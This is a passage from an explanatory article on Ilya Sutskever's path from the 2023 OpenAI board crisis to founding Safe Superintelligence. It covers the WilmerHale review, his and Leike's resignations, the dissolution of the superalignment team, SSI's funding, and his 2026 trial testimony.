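Altman did not get everything he wanted. According to KQED (2026), he testified that he had first proposed replacing the directors with a board of four that included himself. Under the final terms, neither he nor Brockman got a seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The old directors secured some outside scrutiny of him in exchange for giving up their power to act on it. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

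WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024. OpenAI's published summary said that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also said that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever's later testimony agrees with nearly all of this.

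The central finding is narrower than it may sound. Very little conduct *mandates* that a board fire its chief executive, and a board can remove one simply because it no longer trusts him. The lawyers could have accepted much of the memo and still reached the same conclusion. OpenAI did not publish the lawyers' full findings, so outsiders cannot tell which of the memo's charges they believed, or what they concluded about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

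When OpenAI announced the result of WilmerHale's review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. WilmerHale had interviewed Sutskever, but he did not help run the review. He testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. When Eddy asked whether he questioned the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge.

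## Leaving OpenAI and founding Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist after Altman came back, but he had lost his board seat and colleagues rarely saw him at the office. Altman told staff in a message on November 29, 2023 that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how he could continue his work there. Nothing public came of those discussions. Goldman and Kahn (2024) wrote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Sutskever "seemed to disappear", and many people wondered whether OpenAI had pushed him out. Some press sources said he led the superalignment team remotely in the months before he left, while others said he no longer had access to its work.

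### The statements of May 2024

On May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced on X that he had decided to leave OpenAI after almost a decade. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, with Pachocki now leading the research. He wrote that his next project was "very personally meaningful". The blogger thezvi reprinted the whole message and the replies in *OpenAI*.

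OpenAI (2024) published Altman's note to the company the same day. It began, "Ilya and OpenAI are going to part ways," which Altman said was very sad to him. He called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and "a dear friend". Two paragraphs later he described Pachocki, the new chief scientist, as "also easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". Neither Altman nor Sutskever mentioned the firing.

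Pachocki had been at OpenAI since 2017 and had led the development of GPT-4 as director of research. According to the memo, Altman had pitted him against Sutskever. Yet Sutskever praised Pachocki's "excellent research leadership", and Pachocki thanked Sutskever for introducing him to deep learning and mentoring him.

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, left within hours. He first wrote only "I resigned," then explained why that Friday in a thread on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", and his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He joined Anthropic later that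 month.

In his thread, Leike objected to how OpenAI divided its computing power and attention, which he knew about first-hand. He accused nobody of lying and, as thezvi pointed out, did not mention Altman. Some people read the thread as confirmation of the memo, but Leike's complaint was different, since an honest chief executive could have made the choices he disliked.

### Reading Sutskever's farewell

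In that message, Sutskever publicly expressed confidence in the AGI that OpenAI would build under Altman and Brockman, six months after he had sent the directors his memos against both men.

Sutskever may just have been polite. People who leave a company usually say something kind, which tells outsiders very little. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader made this point, and another replied that Sutskever could have said different nice things or left out the part about safety. Leike's two words show that a senior person could leave without praising anyone.

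Money may also have played a part. OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who did not sign within sixty days stood to lose their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign and gave up equity that he said made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised to fix the terms. One commenter quoted by thezvi thought it likely that both Sutskever and Leike had signed. Sutskever did keep his stake, but if Altman's statement is right, he could have kept it without signing. Such an agreement would also explain silence better than praise. Leike presumably faced the same terms, and he criticized OpenAI within days.

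Sutskever may also have meant what he wrote. He could have thought Altman dishonest and still trusted the researchers, or hoped that the new board would keep a closer watch. A reader in the forum discussion suggested that "confident" might cover a 95 percent chance of safe AGI and a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. Sutskever's testimony at the 2026 trial makes it somewhat harder to believe that he was sincere, because he included safe AGI among the goals that Altman's conduct did not serve. But he was explaining his 2023 vote, and he may have been more hopeful by May 2024. He has not explained the farewell in a way that settles the question, and he may have had more than one of these motives.

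### The end of the superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team the same week and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman and Kahn cited. John Schulman, another co-founder, seems to have taken over the alignment work, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a post from the time on the forum LessWrong. Schulman left for Anthropic that August.

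The Superalignment team had existed for ten months of its planned four years. Its best-known experiment, from December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people will have to do if AI becomes smarter than they are. The team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, many of them wrongly, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than its supervisor but well short of its own full ability. The result was promising, but the team did not come close to solving the problem.

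Fortune reported that the team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The writer Zack Stein-Perlman observed that this might be quite little by 2027, since the industry's use of computing was growing quickly.

The team, which had about twenty members in late 2023, was also losing people before its leaders left. thezvi listed seven safety researchers who left OpenAI in the six months to May 2024, including Sutskever, Leike and two the company had fired in April for allegedly leaking information.

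At the trial, Sutskever said that the superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. That view is unsurprising, since he led the team, but it makes it a little odd that he has left it to Leike to complain about how the team was treated.

### His reasons for leaving

At the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI. Sutskever answered that he had "a big new vision, and it felt more suitable for a new company". He said the purpose of that company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was to do "a new and different kind of research". When Molo pressed him on what this meant, he said only that he had a new idea and wanted to try it.

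This matches the farewell message, in which he also talked about a project rather than a grievance. It is probably true but may be incomplete, since he might well have tried a new research idea at OpenAI if he had still been running research there and on good terms with its chief executive. At the trial he said of OpenAI, "I felt like I put my life into it," and WIRED's reporter thought he seemed dejected about no longer being involved.

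### One goal and nothing to sell

Sutskever announced SSI on June 19, 2024, with Daniel Gross, who had led AI efforts at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In their founding statement, they called it the world's first "straight-shot" lab for safe superintelligence, which would be its only goal and only product. They planned to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also wrote that they would not be distracted by "management overhead or product cycles", and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. These commitments seem to respond to what Sutskever had disliked about working at OpenAI.

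OpenAI's founders had tried to control commercial pressure by putting a nonprofit board in charge of a business. In November 2023 the board used its main power, firing the chief executive, and nearly lost the company. SSI's founders tried to avoid commercial pressure by having no business to protect. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the first product would be the safe superintelligence and that SSI would "not do anything else up until then". Without customers, SSI would have no launch dates to meet and would not have to choose between a safety check and a product announcement.

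SSI still needs investors. Sutskever explained why at the trial, while defending OpenAI's decision to create a for-profit arm: "If there’s no funding, there is no big computer." SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By spring 2025 it had raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion or slightly more, although it had around twenty employees and no revenue. Investors were paying mainly for Sutskever's reputation. That gave him unusual freedom, but investors who paid that much will eventually want a return.

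Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross, who was then chief executive, left to join Meta's superintelligence group, and Sutskever took over his job in July. Sutskever later said that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. SSI discourages employees from naming it on their public profiles, to make it harder for rivals to recruit them.

### Sutskever warms to gradual release

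By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure that SSI should release nothing until it had built superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that going straight for superintelligence was still the default plan, but that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually before then. He argued that people find it very hard to imagine a powerful AI they have not seen, so showing them one achieves much more than describing it. He expected AI companies to become far more cautious about safety once their systems felt powerful. He said another, more practical reason to change the plan was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. Even if SSI did go straight for superintelligence, he said, it would still end up releasing it gradually in some way.

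This brings him closer to Altman, who argued for gradual release in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman wrote that releasing steadily stronger systems gives people and governments time to adapt and write rules, and lets developers learn from each release while mistakes are still small. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits a company that earns money from every release. Sutskever still disagrees about the commercial side. He told Patel that competing in the market forces companies into difficult trade-offs, which SSI could avoid. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

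SSI had been using Google's chips since April 2025. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia that was to increase its computing power tenfold, and Reuters reported that Nvidia would invest $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) identifies the hardware. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion and reported that it might be about to show its first product. If SSI releases a language model before it has built a superintelligence, it will abandon the promise Sutskever made to Bloomberg in 2024. He had prepared people for that in the Patel interview, but SSI also has more ordinary reasons to release something now that it has taken billions of dollars from a chip supplier.

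### Who will be in charge of AGI

Sutskever had been SSI's chief executive for about three months when he said at the deposition that choosing who leads AGI will be like choosing between politicians. He expected this "with very few exceptions", and when Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked why, he replied, "That's how the world seems to work." He said of a saint getting the job, "I think it's worth trying." He did not name Altman, and the description also applies to Sutskever as head of SSI, unless he counts himself among the exceptions.

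In the memo, Sutskever had treated Altman's character as a reason to remove him. Two years later, he seemed to think the job selects for skill with power, whoever holds it. This view is bleaker, and his failed attempt to remove Altman may have led him to it.

### What still tied him to OpenAI

By October 2025 Sutskever had almost no contact with the people he had accused. He told Molo that he had last spoken to Altman "maybe ten months ago, a year ago", which would be late 2024, and to Brockman a few months before that. Brockman said at the trial that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" until the firing. WIRED reported that an OpenAI lawyer told the court they had tried to repair the relationship, but that Sutskever had been estranged from both men ever since. The estrangement could have made his testimony harsher, but it also made it less likely that anyone at OpenAI had shaped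 it. He testified that he had not discussed the lawsuit or his deposition with anyone there.

However, Sutskever had a financial interest in OpenAI winning. His stake in the company had grown from about $5 billion in November 2025 to about $7 billion by the trial, Reuters reported. That was a little under 1 percent of the company. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay huge damages to the nonprofit, so a win for him could have cost Sutskever a great deal. Sutskever had received no bills for his legal fees, and he guessed that OpenAI was paying them "because I don’t know who else it would be". If so, he may have felt some obligation to the company, but this can hardly have mattered next to $7 billion in shares.

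Through SSI, Sutskever competes with OpenAI for researchers and investors. Bloomberg estimated in July 2026 that his SSI holding was worth $6.75 billion, nearly the same as his OpenAI stake. A weaker OpenAI would therefore reduce the value of his OpenAI stake but might increase the value of his SSI holding.

Musk's lawyers asked the judge to let them treat Sutskever as a hostile witness, which would have allowed them to ask him leading questions even though they had called him. They argued that his stake in OpenAI made him partial to the company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused, but gave both sides extra leeway because of his "unique position". Sutskever repeated his criticism of Altman, as Musk wanted, but also supported OpenAI's position that Musk had never obtained special promises in return for his donations. He told the jury that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as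 Wang reported. Neither his shares nor a grudge against Altman would alone explain both his criticism of Altman and his defense of the for-profit.

Altman testified the next day. He called the events of 2023 a betrayal and talked about the early negotiations over a for-profit company, when he thought Musk's proposed equity split undervalued the other founders' work. "I really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya," he said, according to Bloomberg Government.
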